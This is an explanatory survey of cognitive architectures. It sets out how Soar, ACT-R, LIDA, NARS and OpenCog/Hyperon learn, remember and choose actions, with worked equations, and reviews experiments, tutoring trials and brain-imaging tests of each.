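The 1987 version could not correct such a rule. By 1989 Soar could do so without deleting or editing any rules. When a result went wrong, the agent returned to the kind of substate in which it had learned the faulty rule, worked out what it should have done, and learned a new rule that overrode the faulty one. Robo-Soar, which controlled a camera and a robot arm, used this method after failing to pick up a triangular block, and learned to avoid the failure.

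More recently, Assanie completely rewrote chunking. Laird describes the new rules as correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, and as general as that reasoning allows. Chunking therefore adds no errors of its own, but a rule for a dry tap would still be wrong. Soar doesn't use chunking where numerical preferences decided the outcome, because such choices involve chance and the same substate might produce a different result next time.

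### Rewards, memories and images

The numerical preferences belong to reinforcement learning, one of the main additions since the 1980s. They estimate how much future reward an operator will bring. After each action Soar adjusts the estimate, and in one of the standard methods that it supports, the adjustment is

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here Q is the old estimate, r is the reward just received and Q′ is the estimate for the next operator chosen. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count. Soar uses these estimates only if the other preferences do not determine the choice. A programmer can therefore write a rule that stops a robot from driving into walls, and let the robot learn from experience how fast to approach an object.

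Laird illustrates the other additions, semantic memory, episodic memory and mental imagery, with a sequence of requests to imagine the word "WOW," turn it upside down, and say when you last saw the sister of the person it now names. The Soar agent for this task builds an image of the word, rotates it and recognizes "MOM." It finds its mother's sister in semantic memory, then searches episodic memory for the last time it saw her.

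Semantic memory returns the fact that best matches a cue. If several match, Soar favors those the agent has used recently or often and those linked to the contents of working memory, a method taken from ACT-R. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision and can replay events in order. It saves space by recording only what has changed, though older episodes gradually take longer to find. The imagery system keeps a spatial model of a scene. An agent can use it, for example, to move an imaginary vehicle along a path and see whether it hits anything.

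These additions meant abandoning two of the eleven hypotheses about general intelligence that Laird and colleagues had set out in 1987: that production rules should hold all long-term knowledge, and that chunking was the general learning mechanism. A practical reason for the change was that chunking only records the results of solving a problem, so to learn a fact from outside, the agent first had to turn it into a problem. Rosenbloom and colleagues argued that this looks more natural if one assumes that new knowledge should always be understood in order to be learned. That assumption may suit a difficult idea, but a robot doesn't need the extra work to remember which room it has just left. Separate memories also keep working memory small, which matters because the computation needed to match rules rises steeply with its size.

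### Simulated pilots and a robot that takes lessons

The largest Soar programs are still the simulated military pilots from the 1990s. TacAir-Soar, developed between 1992 and 1997, has more than 8,000 rules. Together with a sister program for helicopters, it could fly all the tactical air missions of the US forces in large training simulations. According to Laird, the pilots flew autonomously, adapted when the mission or the chain of command changed, and communicated in standard military language. This showed that Soar could apply a large body of expert knowledge in real time, and the work also produced early theories of teamwork. Laird describes the pilots as a success in performance and coordination, but does not say that they learned their skills. The effort of supplying so much knowledge by hand is a problem for the whole field.

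Rosie, begun in 2011, takes the other approach and learns new tasks from a human instructor. In the 1970s, Newell's group had failed to build a production system that could take general instructions, and Rosie comes much closer. A person explains a game in simple English, including its goal, its legal moves and what counts as losing, and Rosie can usually generalize from a single lesson. If the instructor uses a word such as "captured," Rosie learns what it means in that game. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing problems. It has also learned to make deliveries in mobile robots, and to patrol a building in simulation and raise the alarm if there is a fire.

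By handling sixty games, Rosie demonstrates generality better than a program with 8,000 rules for one profession, but it starts with a lot of built-in knowledge about language and tasks. It understands only restricted English and, in Laird's own judgment, doesn't get very far without close human guidance.

### Soar against its designers' own list

The early papers make it possible to check this progress against what Soar's designers themselves thought was missing.

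| Gap identified in 1987 or 1989 | Position in 2022, according to Laird |
|---|---|
| Planning | Agents plan in substates |
| Acting in the outside world | Soar has controlled more than 20 real robots |
| Remembering events | Automatic |
| Taking on new tasks | Rosie learns them from an instructor |
| Learning facts from outside | An agent can choose to store a fact, but none are learned automatically |
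| Inventing new ways to represent a problem | Rosie cannot learn new abstract concepts on its own |

In their 1989 assessment, Rosenbloom and colleagues also noted that a programmer had to choose Soar's top-level task. They thought a general intelligence would need motives for choosing its own, and later work has not clearly solved this problem.

Laird also rates Soar on fifteen capabilities, most adapted from criteria that Newell published in 1990. He gives eight a "yes," five a "partial" and two a "no." The two that Soar lacks are a sense of self and a body of common sense. Newell had rated language a "no" and learning a "yes," but Laird rates both "partial." He marks learning down because agents do not learn new tasks from scratch, and because Soar still has no general way to learn perceptual categories or to predict what its surroundings will do.

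Laird warns against reading a score of eight out of fifteen as more than halfway. Researchers tend to show that a capability works in a few tasks and then assume that it will work in all of them, so a harsher judge might mark many of the eight as "partial." After forty years of work on Soar, he writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing." The one whose absence he feels most is the ability to *bootstrap*, to grow from the architecture and some innate knowledge into an agent capable across many tasks.

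The experiments support this diagnosis. In the eight puzzle, people supplied the description of the board that made the learned rules general. In subtraction they supplied the advice that led to right answers, and for Rosie they supply the lessons. Chunking used this help well but could not replace it, because it only compiles reasoning that an agent can already do. Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense because of missing innate knowledge, the architecture or both. CogRec uses a language model to supply knowledge that Soar's rules lack.

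## ACT-R: how it predicts memory and choice

The builders of Soar mostly wanted to know what an agent needs to solve a problem. John Anderson also wanted numerical predictions, such as how long a person will take to recall a fact, how often recall will fail, and which of two options the person will pick. ACT-R calculates these from a few equations, so experimenters can test it more precisely than a theory that predicts only what people do. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, presents the equations and several of the experiments that support them.

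### Buffers and the production cycle

ACT-R consists of modules that work in parallel. The visual module identifies objects, the manual module controls the hands, the declarative module searches long-term memory for facts, and the goal module tracks what the person is trying to do. Each module has one or more *buffers*, each of which holds one *chunk*. A chunk in ACT-R is a unit of factual memory, such as 8 + 4 = 12, and is unrelated to Soar's chunking.

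Production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. A cook may know thousands of facts about food, but the rules can use only the one that the declarative module has just retrieved. In each cycle, the production system finds the rules that match the buffers, selects one and fires it. The rule then changes a buffer or triggers an action by a module, such as retrieving a fact or pressing a key. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. Retrievals and movements usually take longer, and other rules can fire while they are under way.

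ACT-R can apply only one rule at a time, which seems to conflict with people's ability to sometimes do two things at once. Schumacher and colleagues (1997) had people name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a key to show the position of a visual signal. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds when done separately and 456 and 283 when done together, so they caused almost no interference. Michael Byrne and Anderson reproduced this result in ACT-R. In their model, each task uses the production system for only 50 milliseconds, and the tone takes longer to detect than the visual signal, so the two tasks rarely need the production system at the same moment.

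Later experiments by Hazeltine and colleagues found some interference even after long practice, most likely between 20 and 40 milliseconds. This is within the 50 milliseconds that ACT-R allows, but Hazeltine's group took it as evidence against a central bottleneck. Anderson and colleagues concede that the brain also has direct connections between modules, which ACT-R may need to include.

### Memory as a forecast of what will be needed

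Anderson based ACT-R's memory on *rational analysis*, which begins by asking what problem the mind has to solve and what the best solution would be. People have far more memories than they can search at leisure, so a good memory system should make a fact easier to retrieve the more likely it is to be needed. Anderson and Lael Schooler (1991) studied how well an item's past occurrences predict that it will occur again. They found that the odds depend on how often and how recently it has occurred, and ACT-R uses the same formula for the *base-level activation* of a chunk:

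B = ln(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ)

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth use of the chunk, and d is the decay rate, which modelers usually set to 0.5. Each use adds to the sum, but it adds less as time passes. On this view, forgetting is a sensible response to evidence that a fact is no longer needed.

Two more equations turn activation into behavior. The first gives the probability of retrieving a chunk with total activation A, and the second gives the time that a successful retrieval takes:

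probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − τ) / s))

time = F × exp(−A)

The threshold τ is the activation at which retrieval succeeds half the time, s is the amount of random noise, F converts activation into seconds, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x.

Suppose a cook has used the correct roasting temperature three times, 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, these uses contribute 0.316, 0.100 and 0.032. Their sum is 0.448, whose logarithm, B, is about −0.80. If nothing in the kitchen boosts the memory further, A equals B. With F = 1, retrieval takes about 2.2 seconds. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, it succeeds with probability of about 0.62. If the cook doesn't use the fact for another 1,000 seconds, activation falls to about −2.5 and the probability to about 0.02.

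The figure of 2.2 seconds depends entirely on F. Both F and the threshold, τ, have varied widely from model to model, but Anderson's group found that F is usually close to 0.35 × exp(τ). For a threshold of −1, this makes F about 0.13 and the cook's retrieval time about 0.3 seconds. A modeler who accepts this relationship has one number to adjust instead of two.

### The hippie in the park

Context also affects activation. ACT-R adds a boost from each item that the person is attending to:

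A = B + Σ Wⱼ(S − ln fanⱼ)

W is the share of attention an item receives, S is a constant, and an item's *fan* is the number of facts connected to it. The more facts a person knows about an item, the less the item helps them recall any one of those facts.

Peter Pirolli and Anderson tested this in 1985 with sentences such as "A hippie was in the park." Each person and each place appeared in either one or three sentences, and participants practiced recognizing the same set for ten days. If attention is divided equally among "hippie," "in" and "park," the equations predict that retrieval will take about 44 percent longer when the hippie appears in three sentences instead of one, and about twice as long when both the hippie and the park do. They also predict that retrieval time will be inversely proportional to the square root of practice, so four times as much practice halves it. This is a version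 of the power law of practice that Rosenbloom and Newell had explained by chunking.

The model fitted the recognition times with a correlation of 0.986. The modelers estimated two parameters from the data: 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and responding, and 890 milliseconds for F. These only shift and stretch the predicted curve, so they don't affect the correlation. The correlation is good evidence for the shape that the activation equations predict, although the value of S came from earlier experiments of the same kind.

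### Choosing between rules

Often several rules match the buffers at once, and ACT-R chooses between them by *utility*. In the 2004 version, the utility of a rule is

U = pG − C

where p is the estimated probability that using the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost, usually in time. Random noise is added to each utility and the highest total wins. The probability of choosing rule i is therefore

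exp(Uᵢ / k) / Σ exp(Uⱼ / k)

where k sets the amount of noise. ACT-R learns p by counting the rule's successes, m, and failures, n:

p = (θV + m) / (V + m + n)

θ is the initial estimate and V is the weight it carries. With θ = 0.5 and V = 2, one success raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Without the initial estimate, a single success would make the rule look infallible.

Anderson's group applied these equations to a 1964 experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up. One button lit up 90 percent of the time. The model had one rule for each button and one free parameter, the ratio of G to k, which the modelers set at 2.25. It followed the participants' improvement over 48 trials, and with unlimited practice it would choose the better button 86 percent of the time. It would then be right on about 79 percent of trials, compared with 90 percent for always choosing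 the better button. The model matches people partly because it reproduces their mistake of sometimes choosing the worse button, which an engineer would want to remove.

Current versions of ACT-R learn utility from rewards. According to Laird, each reward updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward. This works much like Soar's reinforcement learning.

ACT-R also creates new rules through *production compilation*. Suppose someone has learned to type 7 in response to the word "vanilla." At first, one rule retrieves the answer from memory and a second rule types it. Production compilation merges them into a single rule that types 7 whenever the person reads "vanilla," without a retrieval. The new rule starts with a low utility and competes seriously with the old ones only after ACT-R has created it again several times, so the skill becomes automatic gradually.

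### A radar operator and a brain scanner

A more demanding test is to give ACT-R a complicated task with most of the model's parameters already fixed. In the 2004 paper, sixteen people spent two days learning to identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen. They identified an average of 12.1 out of a possible 32 aircraft per six-minute session at first, and 30.4 by the end. The model began with the same instructions as the participants, stored as facts, and compiled them into rules as it practiced. The researchers estimated only two parameters from the results, the retrieval threshold and the time needed to understand a term on the screen.

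The model's times were close to the participants' on each part of the task, though the paper gives no overall measure of fit. When the researchers switched off either production compilation or the learning of screen locations, the model improved less. They had simplified some things in the model's favor. They translated the instructions into a restricted format it could read, and assumed it never forgot them. They also excluded about half of the participants' eye movements from the comparison, because these were to places with no useful information, where the model never looked. Even with this help, it is impressive that one set of mechanisms, mostly at standard settings, could account for two days of learning.

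Yulin Qin and colleagues (2003) tested ACT-R with brain imaging. Their participants learned an artificial algebra, in which they rearranged strings of symbols in their heads and keyed in the answer. Each problem required zero, one or two transformations. Participants practiced for five days, and the researchers scanned their brains on the first and last days.

The researchers matched three buffers to three regions of the brain. They assumed that whenever a buffer is busy, the blood-oxygen signal in its region rises and then falls over several seconds. Adding up these responses gives a prediction for the whole trial:

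signal(t) = M ∫₀ᵗ i(x) R((t − x) / s) dx

Here i(x) is 1 when the buffer is busy and 0 when it is not, and R is the response to a brief burst of activity. M and s, which here is a time scale, set the height and duration of the signal. The researchers fitted these two parameters and the shape of R separately for each region, but the differences between easy and hard problems came from the model:

| Buffer | Region | More transformations | Five days of practice |
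|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (keying in the answer) | Motor cortex | Signal comes later | Signal comes earlier |
| Imaginal (picturing the equation) | Parietal cortex | Larger signal | Size changes little |
| Retrieval (recalling the rules) | Prefrontal cortex | Larger signal | Smaller signal |

The signals followed this pattern. In the model, practice shortened each retrieval from 650 to 334 milliseconds, which explains the smaller prefrontal signal. None of the remaining differences between model and data was statistically significant (chi-square values of 74, 87 and 73, in the order of the table, with 69 degrees of freedom). But the published statistics imply that the study had only eight participants, too few to detect a modest misfit, and the parietal value was close to the significance cutoff of about 89.

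The fourth region was the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain where Anderson's group believed production rules run. Rules fire at a steady rate throughout the experiment, so activity there should have been steady too, but it rose during problems on the first day and not on the fifth. The group suggested that the region might be especially active while people are learning a procedure, but had no theory to explain why. They also wrote that their proposal that all neural processing passes through the basal ganglia "is simply false." The scans therefore support the timing of three buffers better than the central production system.

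### Teaching algebra with production rules

ACT-R's best-known practical application is tutoring software. Anderson's group began building tutors in 1983, at first to see whether students would learn well if they were led to act like a production-rule model. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) explains that each tutor contains rules that can solve the problems in the way students should. For example, when a student has to prove that two triangles are congruent, one geometry rule sets the goal of proving that their corresponding parts are congruent.

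The tutor compares each of the student's steps with the steps its rules could produce, a method called *model tracing*. It also has "buggy" rules for common mistakes, such as confusing the x and y coordinates, so it can often explain what went wrong. Across problems, it estimates the probability that the student has mastered each rule, and picks problems that exercise the weak ones. In one study of a tutor for the programming language LISP, students whose feedback was delayed the most took three times as long to reach the same level as those who received it immediately.

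*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) evaluated an algebra tutor in Pittsburgh high schools during the 1993–94 school year. The 470 students who used it scored 15 percent higher than comparison classes on standardized tests and 100 percent higher on tests of the skills the project emphasized, such as using tables and graphs to solve practical problems. These students also followed a new curriculum built around those skills, and they used the tutor in only about 25 of 180 class periods. The researchers acknowledged that they could not separate the tutor's effect from the curriculum's.

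What Works Clearinghouse (2009), a US government program that reviews education research, examined fourteen studies of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the commercial curriculum that grew out of this work, and found that only one qualified as sound evidence. In a project from 2007 to 2013, the RAND Corporation ran a much larger randomized trial in 54 high schools and 68 middle schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' summary, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, reports no significant difference in test scores in the first year. In the second year, students in high schools that used the curriculum scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

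This is a real benefit, though much smaller than the early studies suggested, and it too is an effect of the whole curriculum. Many classrooms also did not use the tutor as intended. In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) analyzed the software's logs from the trial and found that students often moved on from a section before mastering it. The tutors show that a detailed model of how people do algebra can help teach it, but they are weaker evidence for a route to general intelligence, because researchers had to work out the rules for each subject in advance.

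### ACT-R and Soar compared

Laird's 2022 comparison found the two architectures similar in outline. Both have a working memory, a store of skills, a store of facts, and numerical quantities that guide retrieval and choice. An agent in either architecture cannot inspect these numbers directly, although it can notice, for example, that a fact took a long time to come to mind. The main differences are in how much the agent can hold in mind and how it learns:

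| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers with one chunk each | No limit |
| Partial results | Often stored in long-term memory and retrieved later | Stay in working memory |
| A single step | One rule fires | Several rules propose, compare and apply an operator |
| Not knowing what to do next | No automatic subgoal | An impasse creates a substate |
| Making a new rule | Merges two rules that fired in succession | Compiles the reasoning in a substate |
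| Using a new rule | After learning it repeatedly | Immediately |
| Storing facts | Automatic when a buffer is cleared | The agent must choose to store them |

Most of these differences follow from what each architecture is for. To model someone adding up a long column of figures in their head, ACT-R has to repeatedly store and retrieve partial sums. This takes time and sometimes fails, as it does for people. Soar can keep the sums in working memory. Soar's substates also let an agent reason about its own thinking, which ACT-R researchers have explored relatively little.

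To make Soar match the way people learn procedures, Laird's group had to slow its learning by modifying it to use a rule only after learning it several times. Waiting for repeated evidence may also make an agent less likely to act on a bad rule, but Laird's comparison does not test this.

### The Common Model and the brain

In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who had developed ACT-R with Anderson, published a summary of what Soar and ACT-R researchers agreed on, drawing also on Sigma, a newer architecture from Rosenbloom's group. They first called the shared model the Standard Model of the Mind, and it later became the *Common Model of Cognition*. It has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. The components run in parallel and communicate mainly through working memory. Procedural memory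 selects one step at a time, at the same pace as ACT-R's production cycle.

The agreement is some evidence for the Common Model, because the researchers had different aims and had worked on their designs for decades. But the projects were never independent, since they share Newell's influence, production rules and a long history of borrowing from one another. The Common Model also leaves open some points on which they differ, such as whether the basic unit of skill is one rule or a group of them.

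Andrea Stocco and colleagues found a way to test the Common Model with brain scans. They used *dynamic causal modeling*, in which researchers specify which brain regions influence which others, estimate the strength of each influence from the scans, and compare how well different networks fit the data. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, a study of Parkinson's disease, describes how researchers match the model's components to brain regions: working memory to the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory to the basal ganglia, declarative memory to the hippocampus and the areas around it, and perception and action to the sensory and motor cortex. The study cites an analysis in which the Common Model fitted scans from 200 people better than the alternative networks did. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection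 of brain data.

*The Structured Mind at Rest* extended the method to people lying in the scanner without a task. Because there were no real events to model, the researchers used simulated events. They also chose brain regions that had been active across many earlier experiments, whereas Stocco's group had chosen regions separately for each task.

These results support the Common Model as a description of how large brain regions influence one another. This is useful because nobody designed Soar or ACT-R by tracing connections in the brain. But researchers could compare the model only with the alternatives they thought to include, and the result depends on matching each component to the right region. The scan signal also changes over seconds, too slowly to reveal individual 50-millisecond steps. The same connections could carry production rules or a quite different kind of computation.

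The test provides almost no evidence about capability. Everyone in the scanner already had general intelligence, so the data cannot show which features of the brain's organization produce it. Soar and ACT-R both have all five components, yet neither has anything like a person's range of abilities. To find out whether the organization itself makes a machine more capable, researchers would have to build systems with and without it, give them the same knowledge, and compare what they can do.

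## OpenCog, LIDA and NARS: three designs for general intelligence

Soar and ACT-R researchers checked their designs against human data, though to different degrees. OpenCog, LIDA and NARS are also called cognitive architectures, but they had no common standard of this kind, and they make very different claims about people. Stan Franklin built LIDA to implement a psychological theory of consciousness, so a mismatch with people would count against it. Pei Wang derived NARS from a definition of intelligence that covers both people and machines. Ben Goertzel took ideas for OpenCog from psychology wherever they seemed useful, and also borrowed from LIDA and NARS.

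### LIDA: a competition for attention

LIDA, the Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent, implements Global Workspace Theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), the theory describes a mind with many specialized modules, such as those for vision and movement, working at once. The modules share information through a central workspace instead of exchanging it in pairs. The workspace can hold only a little information at a time, so information has to compete for entry, and the workspace broadcasts whatever gets in to all the modules. According to the theory, people are conscious of what is in the workspace.

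Franklin turned this into a cycle that repeats for as long as the agent runs. It relies on *codelets*, small programs that each do one narrow job:

1. Perceive. Incoming data activate what the agent already knows about objects and events. Some codelets combine this with recent memories into a model of the current situation.
2. Attend. Other codelets each watch the model for a particular kind of content. They form coalitions around what they find, and the coalitions compete for the workspace.
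3. Broadcast. The contents of the winning coalition go to all the memories and to the action system.
4. Act and learn. The agent selects an action that suits the broadcast, and the memories update themselves from it.

Suppose smoke comes out of the oven while a cook is chopping onions. One attention codelet responds to the smoke and another to the half-chopped onion. The smoke wins, and the broadcast brings up actions such as opening the oven door. The cook also stores something from the broadcast in memory, perhaps that this oven smokes at high heat. In LIDA, the smoke has to win this competition before most of the system can respond to it, whereas in Soar a rule about smoke can fire alongside any number of other rules.

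LIDA's workspace is small because people's attention seems to be limited. The limit may also be useful in a machine, since it stops dozens of processes from triggering actions at once. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, describe the workspace as a way to coordinate specialized processes. They add that the results of a broadcast affect what enters the workspace later, so the agent can learn what deserves attention.

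The strongest practical demonstration is LIDA's predecessor, IDA, which matched US Navy sailors with new jobs. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) treats this work as conceptual evidence that a global workspace can support human-like functions. That claim is modest, and the task doesn't show that the workspace helped, because a program without one could also match people to jobs.

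IDA also lacked the kinds of learning that make LIDA a candidate for general intelligence. *MIRA* (2019), which adapts these ideas to recommending movies, lists three that Franklin's group added: learning to recognize things, to remember events and to carry out actions. The paper describes LIDA as a conceptual model that is only partly computational. LIDA is therefore a detailed theory of how a mind could perceive, attend and learn, but its best-known working program, IDA, did only one job.

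### NARS: reasoning without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system may receive new information at any moment and never has time to consider everything it knows. Wang treats these conditions as normal, so he designed his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to work under them.

NARS is called non-axiomatic because it can revise any of its beliefs about the world, whereas an ordinary logical system has axioms that no later evidence can overturn. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains Wang's logic by starting with an ideal case, in which the system has all the statements it needs and a statement is true if it follows from them. Wang then removes the assumption that knowledge is complete, and truth becomes a measure of evidence.

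NARS gives each belief two numbers:

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount in favor. The *frequency* f is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the *confidence* c measures how much evidence there is. The constant k is the amount of evidence at which confidence reaches one half.

Suppose a cook has bought four turkeys from a shop, and three were tender. Then w⁺ = 3 and w = 4, and with k = 1,

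f = 3/4 = 0.75

c = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

A restaurant that has bought 100 turkeys there, 75 of them tender, has the same frequency but a confidence of 0.99. If each now buys a tough one, the cook's frequency falls to 0.6 and the restaurant's only to about 0.74. Wang's *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) explains that he introduced confidence mainly to show how easily new evidence can change a belief. The version of NARS in that paper used k = 2, which would put the cook's confidence at 0.67.

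To make decisions, recent versions of NARS combine the two numbers into an *expectation*:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2

For the cook, this is 0.7. With little evidence, the expectation stays close to one half whatever the frequency. Substituting the definitions of f and c gives

e = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

This is the formula ACT-R used in 2004 to estimate a rule's chance of success, with an initial estimate of one half and a weight of k. Two designs with very different aims therefore avoid relying too heavily on small samples in the same way. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) describes NARS as avoiding unwarranted assumptions such as prior probabilities, but NARS makes decisions as if it had started with a guess of one half.

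NARS can also draw conclusions that don't strictly follow from what it knows. Suppose the cook also learns that the shop's turkeys are free-range, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. NARS can infer by induction that free-range turkeys are tender. It carries over the frequency of 0.75 from the belief about the shop, but the confidence is only about 0.42, because a single shop counts as at most one unit of evidence. According to the 2024 comparison, this way of setting the frequency is very different from anything in Bayesian statistics. It is a reasonable way to form a first guess if the system keeps looking for further cases.

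The logic has nine levels, according to *DriftScript* (2026), ranging from simple statements about categories to events in time, goals and self-monitoring. To choose what to process, NARS keeps its concepts in a "bag," each with a priority. It tends to pick high-priority concepts, combines beliefs stored under them, and puts the results back. If computing time runs short, the system keeps working but reaches fewer conclusions, as *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) points out.

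Wang's approach resembles John Anderson's rational analysis of memory. Anderson tested his theory on people, but NARS can meet Wang's goals without predicting how long people take to recall a fact.

NARS has had some practical use. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) used it to assess the risk of a crash from the type, position, speed and direction of nearby vehicles and background knowledge about driving. NARS could show the chain of inferences behind a warning, which is valuable in a safety system. But collision warning is one narrow task, and people had already chosen what information the system would need.

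*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a more recent benchmark that covers a wider range of reasoning. The researchers translated reasoning problems from English into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and ran them in a version of NARS called ONA. They kept only the problems for which ONA's answer matched the known one, so ONA's success on them is guaranteed, and the benchmark mainly tests how well other programs translate English into Narsese. They also assigned the labels "true," "false" and "uncertain" from frequency alone, so a belief with evenly divided evidence counts as true, and one with very little evidence need not count as uncertain. The benchmark shows that NARS can run many formal reasoning problems correctly, but not how often it would fail on new ones.

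### OpenCog: many algorithms sharing one memory

Goertzel and Wang had worked together on the Novamente Cognition Engine. In 2008, Goertzel's group released OpenCog, open-source software derived from that system. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) defined general intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, using limited resources." His definition is similar to Wang's, but he doubted that any single method would be enough. CogPrime is his design for a complete mind, which OpenCog partly implements. He wrote that CogPrime was "not a model of human neural or cognitive structure."

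All the parts of OpenCog share a store of knowledge called the *Atomspace*. It is a hypergraph, so a link can join more than two nodes, unlike in an ordinary graph. Links can also connect to other links, so the Atomspace can represent "the guest thinks the turkey is undercooked" by connecting the guest to a whole statement about the turkey. Each node or link is called an Atom and can carry numerical weights for properties such as how likely it is to be true and how important it is at the moment.

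Goertzel assigned a different method to each kind of knowledge:

| Knowledge | Method in CogPrime |
|---|---|
| Facts | Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a logic for uncertain statements |
| Skills | Small programs, found by simple search or by an evolutionary method called MOSES |
| Events, remembered or imagined | An internal simulation of the world |
| Sights, sounds and movements | A separate deep learning system |
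| Goals | Statements in the Atomspace that compete for attention |
| What to attend to | Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) |

PLN needs more background information than NARS does. Suppose that 90 percent of the turkeys in a shop are frozen, and 80 percent of its frozen goods are on sale. To estimate how many turkeys are on sale, PLN also uses the share of all goods that are frozen, say 20 percent, and the share on sale, say 30 percent. Frozen sale items then make up 16 percent of the stock. The other 14 percent on sale must come from the 80 percent of goods that aren't frozen, which is a rate of 17.5 percent. If turkeys are typical of the frozen and unfrozen goods, the estimate is

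0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74

NARS would multiply the first two figures and get 0.72, regardless of what else the shop sells. The 2024 comparison found that when such background figures are very uncertain, the two systems often produce similar results once each estimate is multiplied by its confidence.

MOSES searches for useful programs by a form of evolution. It generates a population of candidate programs, scores them on a task, and uses the best ones to guide the next generation. ECAN treats attention as a currency. Each Atom has a short-term importance, which determines how much processing it gets, and a long-term importance, which determines whether it stays in memory. Useful Atoms gain importance and pass some of it to related Atoms.

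OpenCog's working memory consists of the Atoms whose short-term importance is above a threshold. Goertzel's group compares the way importance spreads among these Atoms to Baars's global workspace. Wigmore, Goertzel and Iklé (2012) had used LIDA's cycle and its account of working memory in a diagram that merged several architectures. But OpenCog's threshold is a looser rule than LIDA's competition, because any number of Atoms can be above it at once.

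### Help from one algorithm to another

Goertzel's main claim was that these methods would achieve together what none could alone, which he called *cognitive synergy*. Most AI methods come from separate groups of researchers who designed them for different tasks, and he thought nobody had yet combined them properly. If inference gets stuck, the procedure learner can look for new patterns in the data about the concepts involved. The procedure learner can also use inference to draw on past experience, and both can use importance values to select which possibilities to ignore. Soar responds to an impasse by running the same decision cycle on a smaller problem, whereas CogPrime can try a different algorithm.

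*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) reproduces tables from the original design that set out how each of eight processes might help the other seven. The tables describe a benefit for 46 of the 56 possible combinations and mark the other ten as having no significant direct synergy. These benefits are still predictions, but they are specific enough that researchers could test many of them separately. Each benefit also has to outweigh the time spent translating a problem for another algorithm and the risk that the algorithm may return a wrong answer.

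The early demonstrations did not test the claim directly. In the best of them, from 2007 and 2008, a variant of OpenCog controlled dogs in a virtual world. According to Goertzel, the dogs learned new behaviors from imitation and reward, followed commands in English, answered questions, and explored without instructions. They also used what they remembered to guide later learning. This is a good range of abilities for one system, but Goertzel acknowledged that the dogs were not nearly as intelligent as real dogs.

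Other work used only parts of the design. PLN and a language parser generated biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers, and MOSES analyzed biological data. In 2009 and 2010, OpenCog controlled a small humanoid robot through what Goertzel called an extremely simplistic connection to its senses and movements. In 2012, his team was still working toward getting agents in a world like the game Minecraft to use general learning methods to build steps and shelters.

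Goertzel intended a complete CogPrime to be able to graduate from an online university. He described his argument that it would reach human-level intelligence as qualitative. In 2011, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues had likewise presented synergy as a hypothesis in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*. The dogs show that several of the parts could run together, but not that each part did better because of the others.

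### Hyperon and its first conversational agent

By about 2020, OpenCog's developers had found it hard to use and scale up, and it was slow compared with neural network software. They decided to rebuild it almost from scratch as Hyperon. Hyperon keeps the Atomspace but adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves made of Atoms.

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) notes that some algorithms in the older system were ordinary code outside the Atomspace. OpenCog therefore could not reason about them as it did about other knowledge. A MeTTa program can inspect and rewrite other MeTTa programs, or itself. The program works mainly by matching patterns. If the Atomspace contains the statements that Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot, a program can search for anything that "is a robot" and build a new expression about Sophia.

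This resembles the way a production rule matches working memory, but it blurs Laird's boundary between fixed architecture and learned content. Hyperon stores much of its machinery for reasoning and learning in memory, so learning could in principle change those methods too. This would make the system more flexible, but a bad change could damage its ability to correct later mistakes.

The first alpha release came in November 2025. IT Brief UK quoted Goertzel as saying that the team now had "extremely fast and scalable versions" of the Atomspace and MeTTa but still had work to do on the framework. When Sandra (2025), a user of the project's forum, asked what the release covered, the reply listed versions of the same two components and gave a tentative "not yet" on whether the framework could run on the project's new computing network. The release provided tools for building the proposed mind,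 but the 46 kinds of cooperation still needed testing.

In 2026 the project also had an agent, OmegaClaw, that people could talk to. Its control loop is about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*. A language model directs the work and can call two reasoning engines, PLN and the logic Wang developed for NARS. The agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and an Atomspace. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning.

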